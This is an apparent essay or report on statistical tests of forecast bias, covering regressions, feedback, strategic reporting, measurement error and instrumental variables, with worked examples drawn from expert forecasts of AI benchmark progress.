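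Individual professional economists appear to revise their forecasts too far. Broer and Kohlhas (2024), in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, regressed the errors of one-year-ahead US inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2020 on the latest revisions. For the average forecast the slope was +1.12 (standard error 0.29), so the group revised too little, as one would expect when each member knows something different. For individuals the slope was −0.20 (standard error 0.07), so someone who raised a forecast by one percentage point typically raised it 0.2 points too far. This bias is small, since individual revisions explained only 2% of the variation in the errors.

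Two other studies suggest that forecasters overreact to private information in particular. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2024) split the revisions in the same survey into a part that public news could explain and a remainder, and found that forecasters overreacted to the remainder for almost every variable. *Heterogeneous Responses to Signals and the Predictability of Forecast Errors* (Taipliadis, 2025) argues that stock analysts who forecast the revenues of US companies give too much weight to private signals and too little to public ones. Staff at AI companies may do the same with internal results, but few of them take part in LEAP, and a test would need many resolved forecasts from them.

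### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of rapid AI progress may attract investment that speeds it up. A forecast of serious harm may lead to regulation that prevents it, and a widely read forecast about a benchmark may persuade laboratories to train their models for it. Economists call this feedback, and it occurs only when people react to the forecast itself. If companies would have optimised for SWE-bench Verified anyway, as some of AI Digest's respondents expected, the forecaster only has to predict what the companies will do.

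Forecasters who ignore their own influence will look biased. If experts warn of 100 serious AI-assisted cyberattacks and the government's response reduces the number to 70, the error is −30, and the forecast looks alarmist even though the warning worked.

One might expect forecasters who allow for the reaction to be unbiased. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2026), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, show that this is true only if they know exactly how strong the reaction will be. If they are unsure, the best forecast is generally biased, even under symmetric squared-error loss. In their model the outcome is

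y = θ + a + ε.

Here *θ* is the expected outcome if nobody acts, *a* is the effect of the action, and *ε* is unpredictable. Only the forecaster knows *θ*. A decision-maker sees only the forecast *f* and wants the outcome to be close to a target *T*. In the simplest version, the decision-maker responds with *a* = *x*(*T* − *f*), where *x* is the strength of the reaction.

Suppose 100 attacks would happen if the government did nothing, and its target is 40. The government is equally likely to do nothing (x = 0) or to prevent a number of attacks equal to the forecast minus the target (x = 1). Ignoring ε, different forecasts lead to these results.

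| Forecast | Attacks if the government does nothing | Attacks if it acts | Mean error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 40 | −30 | 1,800 |
| 80 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 400 |
| 76 | 100 | 64 | +6 | 360 |
| 70 | 100 | 70 | +15 | 450 |

A forecast of 80 is unbiased, but 76 has the smallest squared error. The government responds less strongly to the lower forecast, so the gap between the two possible outcomes narrows from 40 attacks to 36. The narrower gap reduces the squared error by more than the bias increases it. If the government were certain to prevent half of the excess, a forecast of 80 would be exactly right, and the forecaster would have no reason to report a different number.

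Repeating this for other values of θ gives the Mincer–Zarnowitz line y = −6.7 + 1.17f, so a perfectly rational forecaster would eventually fail the test. The result survives if the decision-maker understands how the forecaster reasons and takes it into account. The mean error is then

½·(1 − √(1 − 4τ²))·(θ − T),

where τ² is the variance of *x* and can't exceed ¼. If the standard deviation of *x* is 0.3, the forecast leans towards the target by a tenth of the distance between θ and T. The slope can be almost anything. With that standard deviation, it is 1.25 if the average reaction is 0.5, but −1 if the average is 0.95 and zero if it is 1.

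Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu tried to explain why the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts for four quarters ahead were persistently biased over ten-year periods, but in directions that changed. The slope was close to 1 in the late 1980s, clearly negative by the mid-2000s and later indistinguishable from zero. Earlier researchers had called this a breakdown of rationality. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu suggest feedback as another possible explanation, though they don't claim it is the only one. Feedback would also make a central bank's forecasts lean towards its inflation target, as Seong and Lee found for the Bank of Korea.

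Investors tend to reinforce forecasts of AI progress, not counteract them, but a similar calculation applies. Suppose a benchmark score would reach 60% without extra investment. A forecast above 50% attracts investment that is equally likely to add nothing to the score or to add 0.6 points for each point the forecast is above 50%. The unbiased forecast is 64.3%, but the one with the smallest expected squared error is 62.1%, which is too low by an average of 1.6 points. An influential forecaster could therefore underestimate AI progress slightly but consistently without being irrational.

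Feedback can explain a forecaster's error only if the forecast influenced the outcome. A forecast by a prominent laboratory head or a government adviser may have that influence. A single respondent to AI Digest's survey could hardly have changed how much money went into AI, so feedback doesn't explain that survey's large error on revenue.

### Forecasts that assume undisrupted progress

AI Impacts asks its respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, so their dates are conditional forecasts. If a war or a ban on large training runs stops AI research for a decade, the condition fails and the dates cannot be compared with any outcome.

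Scoring forecasts that assume no disruption, even when one occurs, would make the experts look too optimistic about progress. If there is a 10% chance of a disruption that would lower a benchmark score by 30 points, a correct forecast that assumes no disruption will be 3 points higher than the average outcome. Federal Reserve staff face a similar difficulty because their forecasts assume a path for interest rates that policymakers may not follow.

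The analyst can test conditional forecasts on the cases in which the condition held. This works if everyone agreed beforehand on what counts as a disruption. Otherwise, people may decide after a disappointing year that it was disrupted and should be excluded. Suppose progress exceeds the forecast by 10 points in each of five years and falls short by 10 points in each of five others, and sympathetic judges excuse two of the years that fell short. The average error over the remaining eight years is +2.5 points, so an unbiased forecaster appears to have underestimated progress.

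### Strategic reports

Forecasters sometimes report a number they don't believe. Asymmetric loss is one reason, and competition is another. Broer and Kohlhas describe models in which only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize. Forecasters then exaggerate their private information, because being right along with everyone else earns them little. In other models, poorly informed forecasters make bold predictions to look well informed, or everyone stays near the consensus for fear of being wrong alone.

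These strategies have different effects on the regression. Take an expert whose beliefs are right on average and centre on 50%.

| Reported forecast | Example: belief of 70% | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belief plus 5 points | 75% | 1 | −5 |
| One and a half times as far from 50% | 80% | 0.67 | 16.7 |
| Half as far from 50% | 60% | 2 | −50 |

Random noise in reports always pulls the slope towards zero, but strategic reporting can move it in either direction. A slope above 1 therefore suggests that noise alone does not explain it.

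AI Digest published a ranking of its respondents, so anyone who cared mostly about coming first had a motive to exaggerate. It is less clear whether people act on such motives. In the models of strategic exaggeration that Broer and Kohlhas examined, forecasters still use public information correctly, but the inflation forecasters in their data gave too much weight to the previous survey's average and too little to changes in unemployment and exchange rates.

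Broer and Kohlhas conclude that the forecasters overestimated the quality of their own information, both in absolute terms and relative to other people's. Ranges that should have contained inflation 95% of the time contained it only 72% to 85% of the time, depending on the method. The survey also publishes individual forecasts anonymously, so forecasters have less reason to shape them for an audience. AI researchers who forecast under their own names may behave differently.

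### Errors in the measured outcome

Benchmark scores contain errors too. A model may do slightly better or worse each time it takes a test, and evaluators may give it too little time or the wrong tools. If the recorded score is y + w, where *w* is the error, the estimated slope becomes

β + cov(f, w)/var(f).

Random errors have zero covariance with the forecast, so they don't change the slope. They scatter the points more widely around the line, which makes the standard errors larger and the test weaker. If the mean of *w* is not zero, *w* also shifts the intercept and the mean error. For instance, if evaluations always underreport scores by 3 points, forecasters will look 3 points more optimistic than they are.

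Errors that are correlated with the forecast change the slope. Companies may have trained their models on the questions of old, well-known benchmarks, and forecasters may also expect high scores on those benchmarks. If this training adds 10 points to the score where the forecast is 80% and nothing where it is 40%, the slope rises by 10/40 = 0.25. A forecaster who exaggerates, with a true slope of 0.75, would then have a slope of 1 and pass the test. Faulty questions lower the slope. If 10% of the questions on every test have wrong answer keys, recorded scores are at most 90% of the true ones, and someone who forecasts true scores perfectly has a slope of 0.9.

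Forecasts can subtly influence verdicts on milestones, because people have to decide whether each milestone has been reached. A judge who knows that experts gave a task a 90% chance may be more willing to accept a doubtful demonstration. Many of the verdicts on the 2016 survey were debatable, so a few such decisions could noticeably improve the experts' slope. Hiding the forecasts from the judges would prevent this.

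In a regression of actual gains on forecast gains, any mistake in the starting score changes both gains by the same amount. If these mistakes are random, they move the slope towards 1, which makes bad forecasters look better than they are.

### The reported forecast and the underlying belief

Suppose noise has lowered an expert's slope to 0.8 and raised the intercept to 10, as in the earlier example. A reader who sees a forecast of 90% should expect a score of 10 + 0.8 × 90 = 82%, even though the expert's actual beliefs were right on average. High reported forecasts are too high because they are more likely to contain positive noise.

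Ordinary regression is the right way to decide whether to take reported forecasts at face value. It needs no correction for endogeneity, because the reader wants to know what typically follows a given report, not what caused it. Whether the underlying belief was unbiased is a separate question, and often has a different answer. To test that, the analyst has to remove the effect of the noise, for example with an instrument, a variable correlated with the forecast but not with the noise.

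| Situation | Slope for the reported forecast | Slope for the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the report | Below 1 | 1 |
| Private information used well | 1 | 1 |
| Too much trust in private information | Below 1 | Below 1 |
| Exaggeration to win a contest | Below 1 | 1 |
| Staying close to the consensus | Above 1 | 1 |
| Feedback in the cyberattack example | 1.17 | 1 |

The reported forecast matters most to people who have to act on it. A government that plans for AI progress sees experts' survey answers but not what they thought before answering. If those answers are reliably too extreme, the government should adjust them, whether the cause is haste, vanity or poor judgement.

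An expert's belief matters more than their stated forecast to anyone who wants to explain or prevent errors. Clearer questions and more respondents can reduce noise, while correcting biased beliefs may require different experts or better evidence. Beliefs may also predict behaviour better than stated forecasts do. A researcher who carelessly types 2040 but believes the answer is 2032 will probably choose jobs and projects with 2032 in mind.

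A correction estimated from one kind of forecast can also fail on another. Suppose the slope for individual respondents is 0.8 because their forecasts contain personal noise. Most of that noise cancels out in the survey's median, so shrinking the median forecast in the same proportion would make a good forecast worse.

The distinction is harder to draw when the belief itself is noisy. Juodis and Kučinskas give the example of someone whose view of the economy depends on whether his football team won the day before. He reports his belief accurately, but the belief is partly random. Forecast data alone can't distinguish him from someone with steady beliefs who fills in surveys carelessly. A correction for noise would remove the apparent bias in both cases, although it is justified only for the careless respondent.

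## Correcting the test with instrumental variables

An expert who believes that an AI system will score 60% on a benchmark may type 70% by accident, but is unlikely to make the same mistake if asked again. Two-stage least squares uses this second answer to estimate the slope that the expert's beliefs would have without the noise. The estimate is useful for judging beliefs, but ordinary regression is still the right tool for correcting the reported figures.

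### Two-stage least squares

In this invented example, an expert forecasts four benchmark scores on Monday and again on Friday. The expert's beliefs are exactly right, but both sets of answers contain noise.

| Benchmark | Monday's answer *f* | Friday's answer *z* | Outcome *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 16 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 52 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 48 | 60 |
| D | 90 | 84 | 80 |

An ordinary Mincer–Zarnowitz regression on Monday's answers gives y = 8.3 + 0.83f, as if the expert exaggerated the differences between benchmarks. The analyst can correct this by using Friday's answers as an instrument for Monday's.

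1. Regress Monday's answers on Friday's. The fitted line is f = 6.9 + 0.86z, which predicts Monday answers of 20.7, 51.7, 48.3 and 79.3.
2. Regress the outcomes on these predicted answers instead of the real ones. The intercept is now 0 and the slope is 1.

The predicted answers leave out Monday's noise because Friday's answers can't predict it. With one instrument, the two steps reduce to a formula. Suppose the line to be estimated is y = α + βf + u. Taking the covariance of both sides with *z* gives

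cov(y, z) = β·cov(f, z) + cov(u, z).

If cov(u, z) is zero, then

β = cov(y, z) / cov(f, z).

In the example both covariances are equal, so the slope is 1. The formula depends on two conditions.

- **The instrument predicts the forecast.** Otherwise cov(f, z) is zero and the formula divides by zero.
- **The instrument is unrelated to the error term.** Here *u* contains Monday's noise and whatever the expert could not foresee, so Friday's answers must be unrelated to both.

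An analyst can check the first condition in the data but has to argue for the second from how people made the forecasts, because nobody observes *u*.

An instrument doesn't have to be a good forecast. If Friday's answers were all 10 points lower, neither covariance would change. The corrected line still passes through the average forecast and the average outcome, so the correction changes the slope and the intercept but not the mean error.

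### From a second forecast to the consensus

Franses credits two earlier papers with using instruments against measurement error in forecasts. Lovell (1986), in *Tests of the Rational Expectations Hypothesis*, reviewed studies of how people form expectations, including a model with measurement error, and found the evidence strong enough to suspend belief in rational expectations. Jeong and Maddala (1991), in *Measurement Errors and Tests for Rationality*, used several sources of forecasts for the same interest rates, stock prices and exchange rates, so one source could correct for the noise in another. They still rejected rationality after the correction.

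Franses proposed using the consensus forecast as the instrument for every forecaster. The data came from 15 organisations, such as General Motors and Oxford Economics, that forecast the US economy for the survey firm Consensus Economics. Each month from January 2000 to December 2013, they forecast economic growth, inflation and unemployment for the following calendar year. Three of the results for growth show the range.

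| Forecaster | Ordinary regression | Corrected regression | p-value, no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Economics | 1.15 + 0.30f | −0.97 + 1.05f | below 0.001 |
| General Motors | −0.98 + 1.01f | −1.82 + 1.31f | below 0.001 |
| Morgan Stanley | −1.14 + 1.02f | −1.04 + 0.99f | 0.27 |

The p-values come from the Durbin–Wu–Hausman test, which checks whether the two slopes differ by more than chance would explain. The analyst saves the part of each forecast that the instrument does not predict, adds it to the ordinary regression as a second variable, and tests whether its coefficient is zero. If the forecast is exogenous, meaning unrelated to the error term, the coefficient should be close to zero. Franses rejected exogeneity for 13 of the 15 growth forecasters and concluded that nearly all of them adjust the forecasts of their statistical models.

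The gap between the slopes also gives an estimate of how large the adjustments are. If noise is the only thing that lowers the ordinary slope, then

variance of adjustments / variance of model forecasts = (corrected slope − ordinary slope) / ordinary slope.

For growth, the median ratio was 28.9%, with 247% for Oxford Economics and −3% for Morgan Stanley. A variance can't be negative, but sampling error could explain such a small negative estimate. The next table covers all three variables and counts the forecasters whose 95% confidence intervals include the unbiased values.

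| Variable | Intercept may be 0, before and after | Slope may be 1, before and after | Exogeneity rejected | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 7, then 2 | 11, then 12 | 13 | 28.9% |
| Inflation | 3, then 6 | 2, then 8 | 7 | 12.6% |
| Unemployment | 1, then 2 | 1, then 3 | 10 | 2.6% |

Franses summarises the results as showing less bias after the correction. That is true of the counts for inflation and unemployment, but for growth many more intercepts differ from zero than before. The change looks even larger in the published estimates, where eight or nine of the ordinary intercepts, not seven, appear to be consistent with zero. The slopes don't clearly improve either, as the median rises from 0.92, which is slightly too low, to 1.22, which is somewhat too high.

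No choice of instrument changes the mean errors for growth. General Motors' two lines cross at its averages for the period, a forecast of 2.9% and an outcome of 1.9%, so it overestimated growth by about one percentage point a year. Franses also notes that the growth forecasts were usually too optimistic.

Some of the apparent improvement for inflation comes from lower precision. The slope for Wells Capital Management rose only from 0.56 to 0.63, but its standard error rose from 0.21 to 0.35. The confidence interval now includes 1 mainly because it is wider.

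Even these intervals are probably too narrow. An organisation that answered every month supplied 168 forecasts of only 14 annual outcomes, 12 for each. If errors for the same year are almost perfectly correlated, ordinary standard errors are too small by a factor of about 3.5. Franses found strong correlation between neighbouring errors and therefore also ran the regressions on monthly changes. But the outcome changes only when the forecasters move on to a new year, while their forecasts change every month, so even efficient forecasters would have slopes below 1 in those regressions.

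### What else the consensus contains

The consensus includes the forecaster's own answer and therefore some of the noise that it should remove. Suppose *n* forecasters share the same underlying forecast and add independent noise. Let *r* be the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of the underlying forecast. If the true slope is 1, the corrected slope is

1 / (1 + r/n).

This is 0.98 with 15 forecasters and a ratio of 28.9%, and it would be 0.91 with only three forecasters. Leaving the forecaster's own answer out of the average removes this problem, because the noise in the other answers is independent of it.

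Leaving out the forecaster's own answer doesn't help with noise that everyone shares, such as noise from the outdated Cybench record on AI Digest's survey form.

The consensus also contains other people's private information, which can make a rational forecaster look irrational. Take the earlier example in which the outcome is y = s₁ + s₂, one forecaster reports f₁ = s₁ and the other f₂ = s₂, and each has an ordinary slope of 1. Suppose the two signals are independent and have the same variance, V. With the consensus z = (s₁ + s₂)/2 as the instrument,

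cov(y, z) = V and cov(f₁, z) = V/2,

so the corrected slope is 2. The forecaster's error is s₂, which is also part of the consensus, so the instrument is related to the error term. Leaving out the forecaster's own answer makes matters worse. The instrument is then s₂ alone, which is unrelated to f₁, and the formula divides by zero.

Real forecasters share a lot of public information, so the distortion is usually smaller. Suppose 15 forecasters all know a public signal with variance 4V, each also knows one private signal with variance V, and the outcome is the sum of all 16 signals. Everyone forecasts efficiently and without noise. The ordinary slope is 1, but the corrected slope is

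(4V + V) / (4V + V/15) ≈ 1.23.

With enough data, the Durbin–Wu–Hausman test would reject exogeneity. Even if nobody had adjusted the forecasts, an analyst who used the ratio formula would conclude that the variance of the adjustments is 23% of the variance of the model forecasts.

That 23% is not far from the 28.9% that Franses found, and the corrected slope is close to his median of 1.22. The resemblance doesn't prove that private information explains the results, since most of the corrected slopes are also statistically consistent with 1. But we can't tell from a gap between ordinary and corrected slopes alone whether forecasters made arbitrary adjustments or knew different things.

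An instrument avoids the problem if it contains only information the forecaster also had. If the forecaster's beliefs are efficient, the errors in them are unrelated to anything the forecaster knew, so such an instrument can be related to the error term only through noise in the report.

### Asking husbands and wives

In *Subjective belief distributions in an Indian consumption panel with fisher households*, Schmidt and Giné (2022) had two independent forecasts of each household's fishing income. They studied about 200 boat-owning families in seven villages in southern India from 2011 to 2015. Every two months, interviewers asked husbands and wives separately to forecast their household's monthly fishing income by distributing 20 beans over 20 income ranges, with each bean standing for a 5% chance. The middlemen who bought the catch recorded the actual income in their logbooks.

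The researchers used each spouse's forecast as the instrument for the other's. The spouses were interviewed on different dates, each without the other present, which makes it more plausible that their mistakes were independent.

| Forecaster | Ordinary slope | Corrected slope |
|---|---|---|
| Husbands | 0.49 (standard error 0.09) | 0.66 (0.11) |
| Wives | 0.50 (0.09) | 0.68 (0.11) |

If noise alone explains the change, the noise's variance is a little over a third of the variance of the beliefs. The corrected slopes are still clearly below 1, with p-values of about 0.003, so noise doesn't fully explain the low ordinary slopes. Among the third of households whose past forecasts were most accurate, the corrected slopes were 0.80 for husbands and 0.87 for wives. Selecting people by accuracy would favour high slopes, but the researchers still rejected full rationality for this group.

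Schmidt and Giné clustered by date to allow for shocks that hit many families at once, which greatly increased the standard errors. Without clustering, the ordinary slopes had standard errors of only 0.02.

Schmidt and Giné also found signs of private information within the villages. When a village's average forecast rose, a household's income tended to exceed its own forecast, so neighbours seem to have known things that the household had not taken into account. The village average would therefore have been a poor instrument. A spouse's forecast could have the same fault. Schmidt and Giné suggest that husbands may not tell their wives all the bad news. If so, the wife's forecast would be a suitable instrument for the husband's, but his would be a poor instrument for hers because it would contain information that she lacked. The two corrected slopes are almost equal, so there is little sign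 of a large distortion.

Another possible instrument was the same person's forecast of the daily catch. Schmidt and Giné used it in some regressions but warned that it can't remove mistakes that affect both the daily and monthly forecasts. For example, a fisherman who is cheerful on the day of the interview may exaggerate both.

### When the instrument is weak

An instrument is weak if it barely predicts the forecast. The denominator cov(f, z) is then close to zero, so small chance variations in it can make the estimated slope enormous or reverse its sign.

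Noise in forecast revisions, for example, can make forecasters appear to overreact, so an analyst could use an earlier forecast error as an instrument for the revision. Suppose that in January 2026 an expert forecasts a score for the end of 2027, then revises that forecast in January 2027. Between those dates, the result for 2026 comes out and shows the error in an older forecast. Someone who learns gradually will revise the 2027 forecast in the direction of that error. The noise in the older error should be unrelated to the noise in the two forecasts for 2027.

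The expert must learn the older error between the two forecasts. If the expert already knew it in January 2026 and used it efficiently, the error can't predict the revision and is useless as an instrument.

In an invented example, a regression of later forecast errors on older ones has a slope of 0.15, and a regression of revisions on the older errors has a slope of 0.30. The instrumental-variables estimate of *b*, the slope of the forecast error on the revision, is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5. Its reliability depends largely on how precisely the analyst has estimated the 0.30.

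| | Strong instrument | Weak instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of later errors on older errors | 0.15 (standard error 0.10) | 0.15 (0.10) |
| Slope of revisions on older errors | 0.30 (0.05) | 0.30 (0.20) |
| First-stage F | 36 | 2.25 |
| Ordinary 95% interval for *b* | −0.17 to 1.17 | −0.42 to 1.42 |
| Anderson–Rubin 95% interval for *b* | −0.16 to 1.27 | Below −1.21 or above −0.21 |

The first-stage F measures the instrument's strength. With one instrument, it is the squared t-statistic from regressing revisions on older errors. The table assumes that chance errors in the two slopes are unrelated.

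The Anderson–Rubin test avoids dividing by an uncertain number. To test whether *b* could be 0.5, the analyst subtracts 0.5 times each revision from the corresponding forecast error and regresses the remainder on the instrument. If *b* is 0.5 and the instrument is valid, the remainder should be unrelated to the instrument. The analyst repeats this for many values of *b* and keeps those that the test doesn't reject.

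With the weak instrument, the data exclude only values between −1.21 and −0.21. An infinite interval correctly reflects how little information the data contain, though it looks strange. The ordinary method always gives a finite interval, as *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (2025) points out, so its result can look informative when it isn't.

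Andrews, Stock and Sun, in *Weak Instruments in IV Regression*, examined how common the problem is in 17 papers from a leading economics journal. In simulations based on those papers, ordinary tests meant to reject a true value 5% of the time sometimes rejected it more than 30% of the time. Most of these failures occurred when the average first-stage F was below 10, a widely used threshold. But keeping only the samples with an F above 10 raised the worst rejection rates above 70%, because those samples were no longer representative. Andrews and colleagues recommend Anderson–Rubin intervals whenever there is a single instrument, regardless of the F.

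The threshold of 10 for F may also be too low. *A New Perspective on Weak Instruments* (2021) found that ordinary tests reject the true value much more often in samples where the corrected estimate is shifted towards the uncorrected one, and that this continues until F is in the thousands. With noisy forecasts, the uncorrected slope is too low, so an analyst would be most likely to call the forecaster irrational in the samples where the correction had worked least.

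Li (2025), in *An Empirical Comparison of Weak-IV-Robust Procedures in Just-Identified Models*, compared Anderson–Rubin intervals with those from tF, a newer method that adjusts the ordinary test for a weak instrument. The Anderson–Rubin intervals were typically shorter on data from published papers, although in theory tF intervals have a shorter expected length.

The Anderson–Rubin test of a Mincer–Zarnowitz slope of 1 is a regression of the forecast error (the outcome minus the forecast) on the instrument. This is the basic efficiency test with the instrument as the known variable. Random noise in the forecasts makes the errors more scattered but does not, on average, create a relationship between them and the instrument.

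The Anderson–Rubin test still needs a valid instrument, however. Berkowitz, Caner and Fang (2008), in *Are Nearly “Exogenous Instruments” Reliable?*, showed that the test rejects true values too often even when the instrument is only slightly related to the error term. If the consensus contains information that a forecaster lacked, it will be related to that person's errors, and the test will eventually reject a rational forecaster.

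### Instruments for AI forecasts

The instruments available for AI forecasts have the same problems. The table gives the corrected slope for an expert whose beliefs are efficient but whose answers contain random noise.

| Instrument | Main weakness | Corrected slope |
|---|---|---|
| The same expert's earlier answer | Some mistakes last | Between the ordinary slope and 1 |
| Another panel's forecast | Different information, shared mistakes | Above or below 1 |
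| Randomised question wording | Wording doesn't affect outcomes | 0 |
| A public trend extrapolation | May predict forecasts poorly | 1, if the expert knew the trend |

**The same expert's earlier answer** would be easy to collect in a panel such as LEAP. It should predict the later answer well, and typing errors are unlikely to recur. But someone who misunderstands a question may do so twice, and someone who remembers the first answer may simply repeat it. In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 20 points for beliefs and 10 for noise, and the ordinary slope was 0.8. If half the variance of the noise comes from errors shared by both answers, the corrected slope is 400/450, or 0.89, not 1.

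The order of the answers matters too. Suppose the expert knows s₁ in January, learns s₂ by June, and the outcome is s₁ + s₂. Using January's answer as the instrument for June's gives a slope of 1, because the expert still knows s₁ in June. Using June's answer as the instrument for January's gives a slope of 2 if the signals have equal variances, because June's answer includes s₂, which the expert didn't know in January.

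**Another panel's forecast** is free of the experts' personal slips and habits. An analyst could use superforecasters' answers as an instrument for the experts' answers, even if the superforecasters always expected slower progress by a fixed amount, because a constant difference doesn't affect the covariances. But superforecasters may know things that the experts don't, which raises the slope. Both groups may also rely on the same misleading chart, which keeps the slope too low. These two distortions could cancel out and produce a slope of exactly 1.

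LEAP's survey of the public might suit this purpose better. Members of the public probably know little about AI benchmarks that experts don't, so their forecasts are less likely to contain information the experts lacked. But their limited knowledge may also make their forecasts poor predictors of which scores experts expect to be high, so the instrument could be weak. Both panels' published medians already contain little noise from individual forecasters, so an instrument would matter mainly for testing individual experts.

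**Randomised question wording** looks ideal at first, because chance decides who sees which version, and the version is therefore unrelated to what respondents know. Researchers also know that wording can move forecasts a long way, as it did when AI Impacts asked either for a year or for a probability. Suppose half the respondents see a version that leads to an average forecast of 70%, while the other half see one that leads to 50%. The benchmark score turns out to be 65%. The corrected slope is the difference in outcomes between the two groups divided by the difference in forecasts:

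(65 − 65) / (70 − 50) = 0.

The result would be zero for any score, because both groups forecast the same outcome. With enough respondents, the analyst would reject a slope of 1 no matter how good the respondents' beliefs were. No other respondent characteristic would work as an instrument within one question either, since the outcome doesn't vary between respondents.

Randomising the wording across many benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. The outcomes would then vary, but the phrasing of a survey question doesn't affect how well AI systems perform, so the slope would still tend to zero. Randomised wording isolates the part of the forecast unrelated to the outcome, but the correction needs the part that reflects belief. Randomising is still useful for measuring how much the wording distorts answers, which in this example is 20 points between versions.

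A public trend extrapolation is the most promising instrument in principle. The analyst could extend each benchmark's past growth to the forecast date, using only figures the experts could see. The extrapolation contains no personal noise and no private information. If an expert's beliefs are efficient, their errors will be uncorrelated with it over many periods, although the two could be correlated by chance in a single year of unexpectedly fast progress.

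With the trend as the instrument, a slope of 1 would show only that the expert used the trend properly. Suppose the outcome is the trend plus a private signal of equal variance, and an expert forecasts the trend plus 1.5 times the private signal. The ordinary slope is 0.77, which reflects the exaggeration, but the instrumented slope is 1, so the corrected test misses it. Broer and Kohlhas found that professional forecasters overreact to some public signals and underreact to others, so the slope could also depend on which public signal the analyst chose as the instrument.

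AI Digest's survey allows a rough trial of the correction with an even simpler public instrument, the starting scores shown to respondents. For the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the corrected slope is 0.89, compared with an ordinary slope of 0.80. The starting scores predict the median forecasts well, with a first-stage F of about 51. But with only four outcomes, the Anderson–Rubin interval runs from −0.4 to 5.0, so we can learn almost nothing about the respondents from the correction. It also can't remove the effect of the outdated Cybench record, because that number influenced the forecasts and is part of the instrument.

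The starting scores are a strong instrument mainly because final scores depend so much on them. To instrument for gains, the analyst would need a trend for each benchmark, and FrontierMath was too new to have one. The median forecast gains were also so similar that even a good trend might not predict them.

### A test without an instrument

*Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020) offers another test for cases in which no instrument is convincing. With enough data, the usual direct test rejects rational beliefs if people report them with even a tiny amount of noise. The paper's test instead compares the overall distributions of forecasts and outcomes. If beliefs are rational, each outcome equals the belief plus an unpredictable surprise, so outcomes should have the same average as beliefs but be more spread out. Noise in the forecasts spreads them out too, but it can't cause a false rejection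 as long as its variance is smaller than that of the surprises.

Suppose beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points, surprises 12 and noise 10. Outcomes then have a standard deviation of 23.3 points and reported forecasts 22.4, so the expert passes. The test thus protects experts whose reports are noisy, but it also misses many real faults. An expert without noise who exaggerated every difference by 15% would have forecasts with a standard deviation of 23 points and would also pass.

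On AI Digest's four benchmarks, the standard deviation was 19.7 points for the median forecasts and 19.4 points for the outcomes. The forecasts were therefore slightly more spread out than an efficient forecaster's should be, but a different result on one benchmark could easily have made the outcomes more spread out than the forecasts.

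## Applying the tests to AI forecast data

No published study appears to have tested expert forecasts of AI progress with separate coefficients for each regime or with an instrument. Existing evaluations are simpler. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities forecasters gave to the actual results, and Prieto's study of Metaculus forecasts compares average errors between kinds of question. Economists already have the tools for a more detailed test, but they usually apply them to far more data than AI forecasts provide.

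### One regression with regimes and an instrument

The starting point is the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression with separate coefficients, where *d* is 1 in regime A and 0 in regime B:

y = d·(α₁ + β₁f) + (1 − d)·(α₂ + β₂f) + u.

If the forecast *f* contains noise, so do both products, d·f and (1 − d)·f. A single instrument *z* can't correct two slopes, so the analyst also multiplies the instrument by the regime, which gives two instruments, d·z and (1 − d)·z.

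1. Regress d·f on four variables: d, 1 − d, d·z and (1 − d)·z. Save the predicted values, then do the same for (1 − d)·f.
2. Regress the outcomes on d, 1 − d and the two sets of predicted values. The four coefficients are the estimates of α₁, α₂, β₁ and β₂.
3. Test whether both intercepts are 0 and both slopes are 1. To test only whether the same line fits both regimes, check α₁ = α₂ and β₁ = β₂.

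The estimate of β₁ equals cov(y, z)/cov(f, z), calculated from regime A alone. The slopes are therefore the same as in two separate regressions, but the combined regression also lets the analyst compare the regimes and allow for shocks that affect both.

Each slope depends on one regime's data, so the instrument has to predict forecasts well in every regime. Suppose the instrument is an extrapolation of each benchmark's past trend, and experts follow the trend closely in quiet years but mostly stop following it after a new training method appears. The invented figures below show how forecasts vary with the trend.

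| | Quiet years | Years after a new method | All years, with one slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of forecasts on the trend | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Standard error | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| First-stage F | 81 | 1 | 72 |

The instrument is almost useless in the years after a new method appears, when people most want to know whether experts were biased. An analyst who checked only the overall F of 72 would think the instrument was strong.

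The Anderson–Rubin approach remains valid in this case. The analyst regresses the forecast errors on d, 1 − d, d·z and (1 − d)·z and tests whether all four coefficients are zero. Testing whether the two slopes are equal takes more steps because their common value is unknown. The analyst tries many values *b*, subtracts b·f from the outcomes, and checks whether the remainder still varies with the instrument in either regime. The analyst rejects equal slopes only if such variation remains for every value of *b*.

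Each regime also needs its own outcomes. AI Digest's respondents before and after the o3 announcement had their forecasts compared with the same scores, so the difference between the two groups' errors depended only on their forecasts. Similarly, if all of a regime's outcomes come from one year, the average error combines the forecasters' bias with the effect of anything unexpected that year, and no regression can separate the two.

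### How many forecasts a test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a bias that really exists. Let σ be the standard deviation of the errors and δ the bias that the analyst wants to detect. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of independent errors is roughly

n = [(1.96 + 0.84)·σ/δ]².

For 80% of samples to exceed the threshold of 1.96, the expected test statistic must be 0.84 above it, or 2.8. If the errors have a standard deviation of 12 points, detecting a bias of 5 points takes (2.8 × 12/5)² ≈ 45 independent questions.

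Detecting a 5-point difference between two regimes takes about 90 questions in each, or 180 in all. Each regime's average has its own sampling error, so the difference between the averages has twice the variance of a single average.

Estimating a slope can require even more data. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points, an analyst needs about 70 questions to distinguish a slope of 0.8 from 1. Using an instrument increases that number, because it uses only part of the variation in the forecasts. An instrument that has a correlation of 0.7 with the forecasts roughly doubles the number, to 70.6/0.7² ≈ 144. The analyst also needs more questions when the forecasts vary less. Seong and Lee found that the Bank of Korea's forecasts varied less at longer horizons, where the fitted line was also further from the line of perfect forecasts.

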